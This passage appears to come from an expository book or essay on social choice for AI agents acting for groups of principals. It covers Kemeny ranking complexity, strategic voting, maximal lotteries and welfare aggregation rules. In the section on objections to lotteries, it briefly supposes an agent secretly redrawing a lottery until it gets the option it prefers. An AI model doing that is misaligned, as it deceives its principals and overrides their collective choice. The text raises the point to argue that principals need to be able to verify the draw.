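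*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) shows that even checking whether a given ranking is the best one is hard. An agent that chooses a ranking for a principal may therefore have no short way to prove that it is the best, even though the principal could prove it isn't by producing a better one.

### Three principals are enough

The Kemeny rule is easy to compute for two voters, because either voter's own ranking is a best ranking. It becomes hard with more voters. Majority preferences form a network, with an arrow from x to y whenever a majority prefers x to y, weighted by the majority margin. Finding a Kemeny ranking means finding the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycle. This problem is NP-hard for networks in general, and enough voters can produce any pattern of arrows, so finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard too.

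Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that the problem is hard for four voters. Their proof puts a new option in the middle of every arrow, so that x → y becomes x → w → y. Breaking all the cycles still requires reversing the same number of arrows, and four rankings can produce any network of this stretched kind. The proof doesn't work for three voters because most pairs of options in a stretched network have no arrow between them, which requires a tied vote, and three voters with strict rankings can't tie.

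The three-voter case stayed open for 25 years. In July 2026, Madarasi and Peters each proved it NP-hard, Peters in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* (2026). Peters starts from a problem already known to be NP-hard, dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each point becomes six blocks of options, with majorities that conflict so that exactly two orders of the blocks minimize disagreement with the voters. One order represents "left" and the other "right". Each link becomes two more options, which add less disagreement if the link's ends are on different sides. Anyone who could find a Kemeny ranking quickly could therefore use it to read off the best division.

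Madarasi also shows that the problem is easy if every majority is larger than two thirds. If more than two thirds of the principals prefer x to y, and more than two thirds prefer y to z, then more than a third hold both preferences and so prefer x to z. That leaves fewer than two thirds who could prefer z to x, so the majorities cannot form a cycle, and the Kemeny ranking follows them. The problem is hard if majorities of exactly two thirds are allowed.

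### Solving it anyway

Hardness results describe the worst case as the input grows, which an agent may never meet. Removing the top option from a Kemeny ranking leaves a best ranking of the remaining options, so a computer can find the best ranking of every pair of options, use those to rank every three, and so on. Twenty options have about a million subsets, so this takes roughly ten million small steps instead of checking all 2.4 quintillion possible rankings. Computer scientists call this a fixed-parameter algorithm because its running time grows exponentially with only one feature of the problem (here, the number of options) and not with the number of principals.

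The agent can sometimes also split the problem into smaller ones. If every option in one group beats every option outside it, the whole group comes first in any Kemeny ranking, so the agent can rank the two parts separately. If twenty options split into two groups of ten, even brute force checks only 7.3 million rankings.

The usual tool for larger problems is integer programming. Each pair of options x and y gets a variable that equals 1 if x ranks above y and 0 otherwise. Linear constraints rule out cycles, and the solver minimises the total margin of the majorities that the ranking overrules. Integer programming is itself NP-hard, but good solvers can solve many real cases. According to Brandt and colleagues, combining it with techniques such as splitting gave the fastest exact methods known in 2016, except for problems with very few options.

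An approximation algorithm finds a ranking whose score is provably close to the best. Copying the ranking of a randomly chosen principal overrules, on average, at most twice as many pairwise preferences as necessary. If a share p of the n principals is in the majority on some pair, any ranking overrules at least (1 − p)n of them on that pair, and the random choice overrules 2p(1 − p)n on average, which is less than twice as many unless they are unanimous. A factor of 2 is a weak guarantee, since such a crude method achieves it. Linear programming improves the factor to 4/3. But a ranking with a nearly optimal score can have a different option at the top, so an agent that chose Kemeny's rule for its properties may lose them by approximating it.

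### Hardness as protection against lying

No reasonable voting rule can remove every opportunity to gain by lying, so Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick hoped that computational hardness would at least keep voters from finding one. They considered a manipulator who knows everyone else's ballot and wants candidate x to win.

Under Borda, a single manipulator can easily work out whether some ballot would make a chosen option x win. The manipulator puts x first, then fills each lower place with any remaining option that would not overtake x. If no option fits in some place, no ballot can make x win. This method fails under instant runoff because one ballot can change which option is eliminated early, which changes where other people's votes go later. In 1991 Bartholdi and James Orlin proved that manipulating instant runoff is NP-hard.

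Computational hardness gives only limited protection against manipulation. With five options there are only 120 possible ballots, and a manipulator can try them all. One method for finding a successful lie under instant runoff takes time that grows like 1.62ᵐ for m options, and 1.62²⁰ is only about 15,500. In experiments by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, this method often found a successful lie quickly with hundreds of options. Under Borda, working out how two people should coordinate their lies is NP-hard, but a simple method succeeds with at most one more manipulator than the minimum.

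Weighted votes can make manipulation hard with only three options. Suppose some shareholders want x to win under anti-plurality, and y and z are slightly ahead. They may have to split their votes against y and z almost exactly in half, and dividing a list of numbers into two equal sums is NP-hard. But the problem is easy if the weights are small, as they would be for most groups that an agent serves.

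In 2012, Elchanan Mossel and Miklós Rácz proved a quantitative version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which gives a lower bound on how often somebody could gain by lying. Take a rule for three or more options that differs from every non-manipulable rule on at least a fraction ε of profiles. On a profile drawn uniformly at random, the chance that somebody could gain by lying is at least 1 divided by a polynomial in the number of voters, the number of options and 1/ε. For such a rule, opportunities to manipulate therefore can't become exponentially rare as the electorate grows. The guaranteed chance can still be tiny, and real preferences aren't uniformly random.

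Lirong Xia and Vincent Conitzer showed that, for a very broad class of rules and under some assumptions about how votes are distributed, a coalition much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can almost never change the result, while a much larger one almost always can. With 10,000 voters, the threshold is about 100. So in most elections, the coalition's size determines whether it can change the result, and no one needs to compute anything to find out. I would not rely on NP-hardness to protect an agent with only a few principals.

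### Control and bribery

An organiser can also influence the result by changing who votes or what is on the ballot, as when Pliny's opponent withdrew the death penalty. Researchers call this "control". Under plurality, an organiser can quickly work out which voters to add or remove, but choosing which options to add or remove is NP-hard. Under approval voting, choosing the voters is NP-hard, and adding options can never turn a losing option into the sole winner if people's existing approvals stay the same. The hardness again depends on large numbers, since an organiser with ten spare options has only 1,024 combinations to try.

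In bribery problems, an outsider with a limited budget pays people to change their ballots. Under plurality, the cheapest plan is to keep buying votes from supporters of whichever candidate is ahead. On the 55 ballots, bribing four of A's supporters is enough to make B win by 16 votes to 14. For Borda, instant runoff and approval voting, the problem is NP-hard. This hardness hinders honest agents as well as bribers, since the same calculation would show how many mistaken or forged ballots could have changed the result.

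### Asking fewer questions

People's time is often scarcer than a computer's, so it matters how much information they have to give. Naming a favourite among 20 options takes 5 bits, while a full ranking takes 62. In 2005, Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm worked out how the number of bits needed in the worst case grows with the number of people and options, even with well-chosen questions.

| Rule | Bits needed grow like |
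|---|---|
| Plurality | n log m |
| Instant runoff | between n log m and n(log m)² |
| Approval, minimax | nm |
| Borda, Copeland, ranked pairs | nm log m |

The last row means that no questioning scheme for those rules can improve on collecting full rankings by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Instant runoff requires less communication because the agent can wait to ask for a principal's next choice until their current one is eliminated. When r options remain, the eliminated option has at most n/r of the n ballots. With 20 options, this adds up to at most about 2.1 extra questions per principal on average.

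An agent that only wants to find a Condorcet winner can run a knockout tournament of majority votes, then test the tournament's winner against the options it hasn't faced. With 20 options, the tournament takes 19 votes. If it is balanced, 34 votes are enough in total, compared with 190 for testing every pair.

Sometimes the ballots are incomplete and the agent has to decide whether it knows enough. Suppose the six principals who rank E first on the 55 ballots had named only E. Under Borda, E gets 134 points however the six rank the other options. D has 124 from the other ballots and could get up to 18 more from these six, and no other option can get more than 115. D and E are therefore possible winners, meaning that each wins under some way of completing the ballots, but neither is a necessary winner, which is an option that wins under every way of completing them. The agent needs to ask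 the six only where they rank D. Under a Condorcet-consistent rule it doesn't need to ask them anything, because their ballots already rank E above every rival, which is enough to make E the Condorcet winner.

If the agent can't ask, it could choose the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, as Tyler Lu and Craig Boutilier proposed in 2011. E could be at most 8 points behind the true winner and D at most 10, so this method picks E.

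Testing for a necessary winner is easy under Borda. For each rival, the agent completes every ballot in the way that most helps that rival. Testing for a possible winner is harder, because completing a ballot to hold one rival back may help another. The possible-winner test is NP-hard for every scoring rule except plurality and anti-plurality, and both tests are hard under instant runoff. All these problems become manageable when voters have equal weight and the number of options is small and fixed.

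### Proofs by computer

Computers can also help prove theorems about voting rules. The usual approach is to reduce an impossibility to a small case, have a SAT solver check that case, and extend the result by induction. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) traces this method to Tang and Lin, who used it in 2008 and 2009 to rederive the theorems of Arrow and of Gibbard and Satterthwaite.

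A SAT solver can verify Arrow's theorem for two people, three options and no ties. There are 36 profiles with six possible results each, so about 10²⁸ functions are possible. Any of them can be described with 216 yes/no variables, one for each combination of a profile and a resulting ranking. Arrow's conditions become logical clauses on these variables, and the solver finds that no assignment satisfies every clause.

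Suppose a function for three people met the conditions. Making two of them always vote identically gives a function for two people, which must have a dictator. If the dictator were the third person, that person would prevail against both others and would already have been a dictator in the original function. The dictator must therefore be the merged pair, whichever two people we merge. So any two people who agree get their way, which is majority rule, and majority rule can produce a cycle. Similar steps cover more people and more options.

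SAT solvers become much slower as the number of voters grows, which is a problem for committee elections, where the number of seats varies too. Berker and colleagues (AAAI 2026) studied whether some committee is always in the core, meaning that no group of voters could use its proportional share of the seats to get something all its members prefer. Whether an election has such a committee depends only on what share of the voters approves each set of options. With seven options there are 128 such shares, however many people vote. Berker and colleagues used mixed-integer programming, in which only some variables must be whole numbers, to search for the shares that come closest to leaving the core empty.

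With up to seven options, the core was never empty. For k seats, there was always a committee against which every challenge fell short by at least 1/(k(k + 1)) of the voters. The smallest gap was about 2.4%, far larger than the solver's tolerance of 0.01%. The computation for choosing three of seven options took up to two and a half hours on a laptop, but the one for four of eight didn't finish in 72 hours. The pattern suggests a general theorem, but nobody has found the induction step that would prove it. The same approach disproved a conjecture that the core is equivalent to a certain condition on prices, by finding a counterexample with four options and two seats.

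Later work has made such computations easier to check. *The Deterministic Hare Core Is Nonempty for Nine-Seat Approval Elections* (2026) supports its result with exact fractions, which avoid rounding errors, and with programs that anyone can rerun. Fang (2026), in *Sparse Disapproval Guarantees a Nonempty Hare Core*, ran more than 12 million checks on small elections in which each voter disapproves of at most two options. These checks could have exposed a mistake, but the theorem, which covers such elections of any size, rests on an ordinary proof.

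Proof assistants such as Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step, can verify general arguments as well as finite cases. Peters's result on three voters is an example. GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, found a construction for five voters after working alone for less than seven hours, and later found one for three voters in about four hours. Peters simplified the three-voter construction with help from AI models, then used Anthropic's Claude models to formalise its correctness proof in Lean. Peters wrote the paper personally because current models are "really very bad at explaining their thinking to humans".

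## Choosing by lottery

A coin toss can settle a tie between two options without favouring anybody, and a lottery can do the same for larger ties. If one person ranks x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, giving each option an equal chance treats everyone alike. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also doesn't cover lottery rules, so some of them might be both strategyproof and fair.

### Drawing one ballot

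The simplest lottery rule, random dictatorship, draws one ballot at random and chooses the option it ranks first. It is strategyproof because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter does best by having ranked their true favourite first. Each option's probability of winning equals its share of first places, which on Malkevitch's 55 ballots is 33% for A, 22% for B, 18% for C, 16% for D and 11% for E. Minority favourites keep some chance of winning, clones of one option don't change the odds of the others, and the agent needs to ask people only for their favourites.

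*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) identifies which other lottery rules are strategyproof. Each principal submits a strict ranking, and a rule is strategyproof if no principal can raise their expected utility by lying, whatever utilities underlie their ranking. Another strategyproof rule is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. Gibbard proved that every strategyproof lottery rule is a random mixture of rules that each either depend on a single principal's ballot or restrict the result to a fixed pair of options.

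Drawing pairs can produce a winner that everybody ranks below some option that wasn't drawn. If we require that this never happen, and there are at least three options, only mixtures of dictatorships remain, a corollary that Gibbard credits to Hugo Sonnenschein. A rule confined to x and y can't be part of the mixture, because everyone might prefer z to both. Suppose instead that a rule depends only on one principal's ballot, and that this principal ranks x above y. The result would be the same if everyone else also ranked x above y, and then y couldn't win. So that principal's favourite always wins. If the principals must also have equal influence, each has the same chance of being the dictator.

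However, random dictatorship ignores compromises. Suppose one principal values x, y and z at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Random dictatorship picks x or z, so each principal expects 0.5, whereas y would give both 0.9. Gibbard generalized this example in a second corollary. If a strategyproof rule for three or more options never selects a lottery when everybody would prefer another, it must have an ordinary dictator. Gibbard concluded that all strategyproof lottery rules are "grossly defective".

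Much of the problem in the second corollary comes from the missing information about utilities rather than from strategyproofness. If both principals valued y at only 0.1, they would both prefer the coin toss between x and z to y. A rule that uses only rankings gives the same result in this case as in the earlier one, so in this example it can meet Gibbard's condition only by giving one principal their favourite for certain.

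A strategyproof rule can give compromises a slightly better chance if it sometimes picks bad options. Suppose the agent draws two of the m options at random and holds a vote between them. A Condorcet winner then wins whenever it is drawn, which has probability 2/m. *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, 2022) shows that no other anonymous, neutral and strategyproof rule guarantees a Condorcet winner as much. On the 55 ballots, E would get 40% instead of 11%, but with 20 options the guarantee is only 10%. The paper also shows that the less probability a strategyproof rule gives to options that everyone ranks below the same other option, the closer it must be to random dictatorship.

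### A lottery that no other lottery beats

An agent that gives up strategyproofness can use majority margins instead. The margins define a game in which two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice, and each player's payoff is the majority margin of their option over the other player's. The payoffs below are for the earlier group of nine principals whose majorities form a cycle.

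| Option named | Against x | Against y | Against z |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| y | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| z | 5 | −3 | 0 |

This game is rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes. A player who always names the same option will lose to an opponent who notices, so choosing at random is safer. Let p, q and r be the probabilities of naming x, y and z. The expected payoff is 5r − q against x, p − 3r against y, and 3q − 5p against z. All three are zero when q = 5r and p = 3r. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the player should name x with probability 3/9, y with probability 5/9 and z with probability 1/9. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

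An agent can use the same probabilities to choose for the group. They form a maximal lottery, meaning that its expected margin is at least zero against every option, and therefore against every other lottery. So if we draw one option from the maximal lottery, a second from any other lottery, and a principal at random, the principal is at least as likely to prefer the first option as the second.

Unlike a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always exists. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that in a game like this, where one player's gain is the other's loss, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff, and the two guarantees add up to zero. The players here are in identical positions, so both guarantees are zero. With strict rankings and an odd number of principals, there is exactly one maximal lottery, and a computer can find it quickly by linear programming.

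If there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery gives it probability 1. Any lottery that gives some probability to other options has a negative expected margin against the Condorcet winner, because those options all lose to it and the winner only ties with itself. On the 55 ballots, the maximal lottery always picks E.

*Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) extends the game by letting one player draw several options, which leads to "stable lotteries" with better guarantees about total welfare. Another extension, Nash learning from human feedback, trains language models directly on pairwise preferences. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) cover it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

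### What singles out maximal lotteries

The French mathematician Germain Kreweras described maximal lotteries in 1965, and the American decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied them in more detail in 1984. Fishburn also allowed variants that transform the margins first. For example, cubing the margins in the nine-voter cycle raises y's probability from 56% to 82%. So we need a reason to use the plain margins, beyond saying that the agent should play the game well.

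Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) found one in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* by combining two conditions. Population-consistency, a weaker form of reinforcement, requires that a lottery chosen by two separate groups also be chosen when the groups are pooled. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because margins add up, so if no option beats a lottery in either group, none beats it in the pooled vote. The cubed version can fail this condition when there are four or more options.

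Composition-consistency has two requirements when several clones replace an option. The other options' probabilities must stay the same, and the clones must split the original's probability in the same proportions as they would if they were the only options. For example, if everyone in the nine-voter cycle ranks a copy of x just below x, then x keeps its probability of 3/9 and the copy gets zero. Random dictatorship meets the first requirement but not the second.

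Maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both conditions, which no rule that returns only sets of tied winners can do. Brandl and colleagues proved this for a model that records only what share of the voters hold each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the result to finite groups of voters. They assume an unlimited supply of possible options and a few technical conditions, such as that duplicating every ballot changes nothing and that adding some single ballot can resolve any tie between lotteries.

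Population-consistency is weaker than it sounds, however, because it applies only when two groups choose exactly the same lottery, which they seldom do. Suppose that in one group of nine, x beats y by 3, y beats z by 1 and z beats x by 5, so y gets probability 5/9. In another group of nine, y beats x by 1, z beats y by 1 and x beats z by 7, so y gets 7/9. When the groups merge, x beats both rivals by 2 and wins for certain, so y has no chance even though it had more than half the probability in each group.

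Maximal lotteries also avoid a form of the no-show paradox. If a voter abstains, the resulting lottery is never more likely to give them a better outcome than a worse one, compared with the lottery they would get by voting.

The other main argument is a version of Arrow's theorem. In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) assume that individuals and the group have preferences over lotteries as well as single options. IIA then requires the group's preferences among lotteries over some set of options to depend only on how individuals compare those lotteries. Preferences must satisfy continuity, convexity and a symmetry condition, but needn't be transitive. With at least five options and a sufficiently rich range of possible preferences, exactly one anonymous method satisfies Pareto and IIA. It compares lotteries by their expected majority margins, so its top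 choice is the maximal lottery.

The theorem restricts individual preferences as well as the group's, because it holds only if everyone prefers one lottery to another exactly when it is more likely to produce the better option. Under this rule, a patient who ranks a full cure above a partial cure and a partial cure above death must be indifferent between the partial cure and a coin toss between the other two. Most people aren't, and standard expected utility theory doesn't require them to be. The rule can also produce cyclic preferences. Someone who ranks w above x, x above y, and y above z prefers y for certain to lottery A (2/5 on w, 3/5 on z), A to lottery B (3/5 on x, 2/5 on z), and B to y.

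Brandl and Brandt reply that cycles like this are harmless, because an agent who may mix the options always has a best choice, and they cite experiments in which people compare lotteries this way. But the theorem rules out differences in how strongly people feel, so it is a weak argument for using maximal lotteries when some outcomes are disastrous. The argument from merged groups and clones is better, since it doesn't depend on how people compare lotteries.

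### Efficiency against honesty

Gibbard's definition of strategyproofness is strict, because a rule fails even if a lie would help only somebody with very unusual utilities. *Proving the Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness via SMT Solving* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2016) uses a weaker definition, which counts a lie only if it raises the liar's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits the liar's true ranking. Similarly, a lottery counts as inefficient only if another lottery would be better for somebody and worse for nobody, whatever utilities fit the rankings.

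Even these weak conditions conflict when there are at least four options and at least four principals, who may rank options as equal. No anonymous and neutral lottery rule is then both efficient and strategyproof. A computer found the proof, which uses 47 profiles, and a proof assistant checked it. Nobody knows whether the result holds without neutrality.

The possibility of ties is essential because random dictatorship satisfies both conditions when all rankings are strict. If the first ballot drawn has several favourites, the natural extension is to draw another ballot to choose among them, and so on. But Brandl and colleagues show that this can be inefficient with four principals.

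| Principal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w and y | x and z | |
| 2 | x and z | w and y | |
| 3 | w and z | x | y |
| 4 | x and y | w | z |

The extended rule gives w and x a probability of 7/24 each, and y and z 5/24 each. A coin toss between w and x would be just as good for principals 1 and 2 and better for principals 3 and 4. All four would still have an even chance of a favourite, but principals 3 and 4 would no longer risk their last choice.

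Maximal lotteries are efficient but not strategyproof. In the nine-voter cycle, three principals rank the options z, x, y. If one of them reports x, z, y, the margin of z over x falls from 5 to 3, and the lottery becomes 3/7 for x, 3/7 for y and 1/7 for z. The chance of the liar's favourite rises from 11% to 14% and that of their last choice falls from 56% to 43%, so they gain whatever their utilities are. A single liar has less to gain when a Condorcet winner exists, because they are then at least as likely to get something worse than the Condorcet winner as something better. They might still take the gamble if they care a great deal about their favourite.

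### Objections to leaving it to chance

A lottery is fair only before the draw, because afterwards a majority will prefer another option to the one drawn. In the nine-voter cycle, seven principals would prefer z if the agent draws x, five would prefer x if it draws y, and six would prefer y if it draws z. Any fixed choice has the same problem, so this is not a reason to prefer a fixed choice to a lottery. But someone who accepts the earlier argument for y, that it is the only choice that extra supporters can't cause to lose, should see the 4/9 chance of getting something else as a real drawback. The case for a lottery is stronger when the options are exactly tied than when the margins differ.

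A small change in the ballots can also shift the probabilities a lot. If one of the two principals who rank x, y, z moves y above x, y becomes the Condorcet winner and its probability jumps from 5/9 to 1. Majority voting between two options is just as sensitive when the vote is close. The problem mostly disappears in larger groups. With 900 voters in the same proportions, one person making the same switch raises y's probability by about 0.1 percentage points. Random dictatorship never has such jumps, since one of n ballots can move only 1/n of the probability.

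Many people also dislike settling grave matters by chance. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig concede that many would see a lottery for the US presidency as a failure of democracy, although the ancient Athenians chose officials by lot. They reply that maximal lotteries use chance only when there is no clear Condorcet winner, which is very rare in large elections. Random dictatorship, by contrast, uses chance almost every time. Their reply is weaker for small groups, where ties and cycles are more common. The principals also need to be able to check the draw, since an agent that draws in private could redraw until it gets the option it wants.

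Sometimes the agent can avoid chance by treating the probabilities as shares of time or money. In an example from Brandl and Brandt, 100 delegates disagree about four proposed budgets, and the majorities form a cycle. The maximal lottery gives probability 1/6 to each of two proposals, 2/3 to a third and zero to the fourth. Blending the proposals in those proportions puts 25% of the money into education, 26.7% into transport, 30% into health and 18.3% into the military. This assumes that delegates value blends in proportion to what goes into them, which may be wrong for a project such as a bridge that can't be built with half the money.

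Lotteries are easiest to accept for small, frequent decisions, such as where colleagues eat lunch. Over 90 lunches, the nine-voter lottery would pick y about 50 times, x about 30 times and z about 10 times, and a fixed rota could produce the same split without chance. *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (Brandl and Brandt, 2021) describes a way to make such repeated decisions without collecting rankings. Each ball in an urn is labelled with an option. In each round, a random person draws two balls and picks the option they prefer, which becomes that round's decision. They relabel the other ball to match and put both back. Occasionally somebody relabels a random ball with a random option, so that no option disappears for good. If the urn is large and these random changes are rare, the decisions come close to a maximal lottery in the long run, even if people join or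 leave along the way. But early rounds can produce options that everyone ranks below some other option.

Maximal lotteries also have a weakness when the same group votes repeatedly. If five of nine colleagues always prefer one restaurant and the other four always prefer another, the five get their choice every day. Random dictatorship would give the four their choice on about four days in nine.

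## Ranking outcomes by people's welfare

Voting rules and lotteries based on rankings do not use information about how well off each option would leave people. A planner or trustee may have some of this information and want to use it. Suppose the numbers below measure the welfare of three principals under three options.

| Option | Principal 1 | Principal 2 | Principal 3 | Sum | Lowest | Product |
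|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | 10 | 1 | 21 | 1 | 100 |
| y | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 | 210 |
| z | 9 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 3 | 216 |

Utilitarians maximise total welfare, so they pick x. Someone who puts the worst-off person first picks y, and someone who maximises the product of people's welfare levels picks z.

Multiplying principal 3's numbers by ten might only change the unit, like switching from centimetres to millimetres. The sums then become 30, 63 and 47, so the utilitarian switches to y. The lowest numbers become 10, 6 and 8, so the person who puts the worst-off first switches to x. Outcome z still has the highest product. An agent therefore can't choose between these formulas until it knows what the numbers mean.

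### Which rescalings matter

Amartya Sen's framework from 1970 makes that question precise. The input is a welfare function for each person, which assigns a number to every option, and the output is a collective ranking. An invariance condition specifies which rescalings of the numbers carry no information, and the ranking must stay the same under all of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement about welfare is meaningful only if it stays true under every such rescaling. For example, principal 3 loses more than principal 1 gains if the agent picks x instead of y, but that comparison is meaningless if the condition lets us divide principal 3's numbers by ten and leave principal 1's unchanged.

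In the table below, u is a person's welfare, a is a positive number, and a subscript i means that the number can differ from person to person.

| What the agent can compare | Rescalings that change nothing | Rules this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between people | aᵢu + bᵢ | Dictatorship |
| Gains | au + bᵢ | Sum |
| Levels | The same increasing function for everyone | Worst-off first |
| Gains and levels | au + b | Both of these, and weights that depend on rank |
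| Gains, levels and distance from zero | au | All of these, and extra weight for low welfare |
| Percentage changes from a fixed zero | aᵢu | Product |

IIA is weaker here than in Arrow's theorem. It lets the collective ranking of two options depend on everyone's welfare numbers for those two options, but not for any others.

Even so, cardinal welfare doesn't avoid Arrow's result unless the agent can compare people. D'Aspremont and Gevers (1977) explain why in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*. Suppose principal 3 gets 1 from x and 5 from y. Multiplying by 25 and subtracting 24 gives 1 and 101. A rule that ignores such rescalings must treat a gain of 4 and a gain of 100 alike, so it can use only principal 3's preference for y. Principal 3's welfare from a third option would help show whether the gap is large by their own standards, but IIA excludes that information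 when the rule ranks x and y.

### Comparing gains

D'Aspremont and Gevers proved that if the agent can compare people's gains in welfare but not their levels of welfare, the utilitarian sum is the only rule that satisfies unrestricted domain, ordering, IIA, anonymity and strong Pareto. Strong Pareto means that one option ranks above another if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody, and that two options tie if everybody is equally well off under both.

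The proof first shows that options with equal totals must tie. For example, (10, 10, 1) and (9, 8, 4) both add up to 21. Subtracting the smaller of each person's two numbers from both leaves (1, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 3), without changing anyone's gain or loss. By anonymity, we can reorder these as (2, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 0). Subtracting again leaves (0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0), which are the same apart from the order, so the original options tie. An option with a higher total then wins by strong Pareto.

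Critics of the sum usually object that it ignores how welfare is distributed. In the opening example, the welfare of principals 2 and 3 adds up to 11 under every option, so the sum ranks the options by principal 1's welfare alone. Utilitarians can reply that they still have reason to redistribute income, since an extra pound usually raises a poor person's welfare more than a rich person's. But the theorem gives no reason to ignore inequality in welfare itself, because it rules out concern for the worst-off by assuming that nobody can tell who is worse off.

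### Comparing levels

If the agent can compare people's levels of welfare but not their gains, it can rank options by the welfare of the worst-off person. Leximin breaks ties by comparing the welfare of the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. The philosopher John Rawls endorsed a principle of this form, but applied it to the distribution of goods such as income and liberties rather than to welfare.

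The argument for leximin starts with a case where two people disagree about a pair of options, everyone else is indifferent, and one of the two is worse off than the other under both options. An increasing function can turn any four different welfare levels into any other four in the same order, so the agent can't tell a large gain from a small one. It must therefore always side with the worse-off person or always with the better-off one. (A tie is impossible, because slightly lowering one person's welfare under one option would leave the order of the four levels unchanged but break the tie by strong Pareto.) D'Aspremont and Gevers rule out always favouring the better-off person with a condition they call minimal equity. Together with earlier work by Peter Hammond and Steven Strasnick, this leaves only leximin.

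We can see why y beats x by going through two intermediate outcomes. Moving from x = (10, 10, 1) to (10, 6, 3) helps principal 3 at the expense of principal 2, who is better off than principal 3. Moving to (7, 6, 4) helps principal 3 at the expense of principal 1, who is also better off. Moving to y = (7, 6, 5) helps principal 3 and hurts nobody. Each step is an improvement, so y is better than x.

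Leximin can require enormous sacrifices. It favors raising one person's welfare from 1 to 1.01 even if a million others fall from 10 to 2. The theorem doesn't make this more plausible, because it assumes an agent who can't tell that the gain is tiny and the losses are large.

The argument also requires separability, the condition that the ranking of two options does not depend on the welfare levels of people who are equally well off under both. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, defend a version of this condition for people who have already died. It would be strange for our choice of health policy to depend on how well their lives went if nothing we do now can affect that.

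### Compromises between the two

Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 that even if an agent can compare both gains and levels, anonymity, strong Pareto, separability and minimal equity rule out a compromise between the sum and leximin. With at least three people, these conditions leave only leximin and rules that follow the sum whenever the totals differ. Eric Maskin showed the same year that only the sum is left if small changes in welfare also mustn't cause jumps in the ranking. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, objects that even with this much information, the available rules must be insensitive to a range of distributional issues.

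One way to avoid this problem is to give up separability. Generalised Gini rules, named after a common measure of inequality, give each person a weight that depends on their rank. With weights of 1 for the best-off, 3 for the middle person and 5 for the worst-off, x scores 45, y scores 50 and z scores 48. But a bystander's level of welfare can then change the result. Suppose one person gets 2 from option p and 4 from option q, while another gets 9 from p and 5 from q. If a third person has 0 either way, q wins by 17 to 15. If the third person has 10 either way, p wins by 47 to 45. This dependence on bystanders may be acceptable for an agent with a fixed group of principals who care about inequality among themselves, but is hard to accept if the bystander died long ago.

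Prioritarian rules keep separability. They transform each person's welfare so that gains count for more when the person is badly off, and then add up the results. If the transformation is the square root, x scores 7.32, y scores 7.33 and z scores 7.56, so z wins. But the agent now needs to know where zero is on the welfare scale. If we add 10 to everybody's welfare under every option, the same rule picks x. Blackorby and colleagues also object that the agent would have to compare gains in transformed welfare, and such comparisons are hard to justify for anything but the plain sum. Prioritarians can answer that the transformation expresses a moral view about who should come first and doesn't measure anything, but they still need a scale with a meaningful zero to apply it to.

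### The Nash product

The product is named after the mathematician John Nash. Its ranking of the options doesn't depend on the unit used to measure each person's welfare, because multiplying one person's numbers by ten multiplies the product for every option by ten. The proof for the sum also works here if we replace each number with its logarithm. Multiplying somebody's welfare by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so the agent must rank options by the sum of the logarithms, which gives the same ranking as the product.

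*Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) uses this property to study how much welfare a group loses when its members act selfishly. In an example game, rescaling one player's payoffs changes the measured loss if welfare is the sum of payoffs, but not if it is the product.

The product works only for options that leave everybody above zero, since two negative numbers have a positive product. Using it still involves some comparison between people. Moving from x to z lowers principal 1's welfare by 10% and principal 2's by 20%, but triples principal 3's. This multiplies the product by 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.16, so z ranks above x. The ranking treats equal percentage changes as equally important, and somebody who thinks principal 3 has very little at stake could object to that.

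Some rules need even less information. An agent that knows only who would fall below some threshold, such as a poverty line, can choose the option that leaves the fewest people below it. With a threshold of 4, that option is y. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) concludes that social choice doesn't strictly require comparing welfare between people, but that the old claim that it does still holds on a broader reading. That seems right, because using a shared threshold or equating percentage changes still involves some view about how people's situations compare.

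### Putting people on the same scale

An agent needs a common unit to add up people's welfare. Range normalisation is a simple way to get one, scoring each person's worst option 0 and their best 1. Here x scores 2, z about 1.67 and y 1, however we scaled the original numbers. Now add an option w worth (0, 0, 1), which everybody likes less than y and z. It widens the ranges of principals 1 and 2, so the normalised gaps between their other options shrink. The scores become 2 for x, 2.3 for y and 2.2 for z, so y wins. A principal who can propose bad options can therefore change the result.

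Variance normalisation instead rescales each person's numbers to have the same variance across the options. The result depends less on a single extreme option, though adding w still changes the winner from x to y. Unlike range normalisation, this method lets people change the result by adding copies of existing options.

Both methods assume that everyone has about the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related objection about expensive tastes. If one person is happy with cheap food and another only with caviar, it isn't obviously fair to treat them as equally well off when each gets their favourite.

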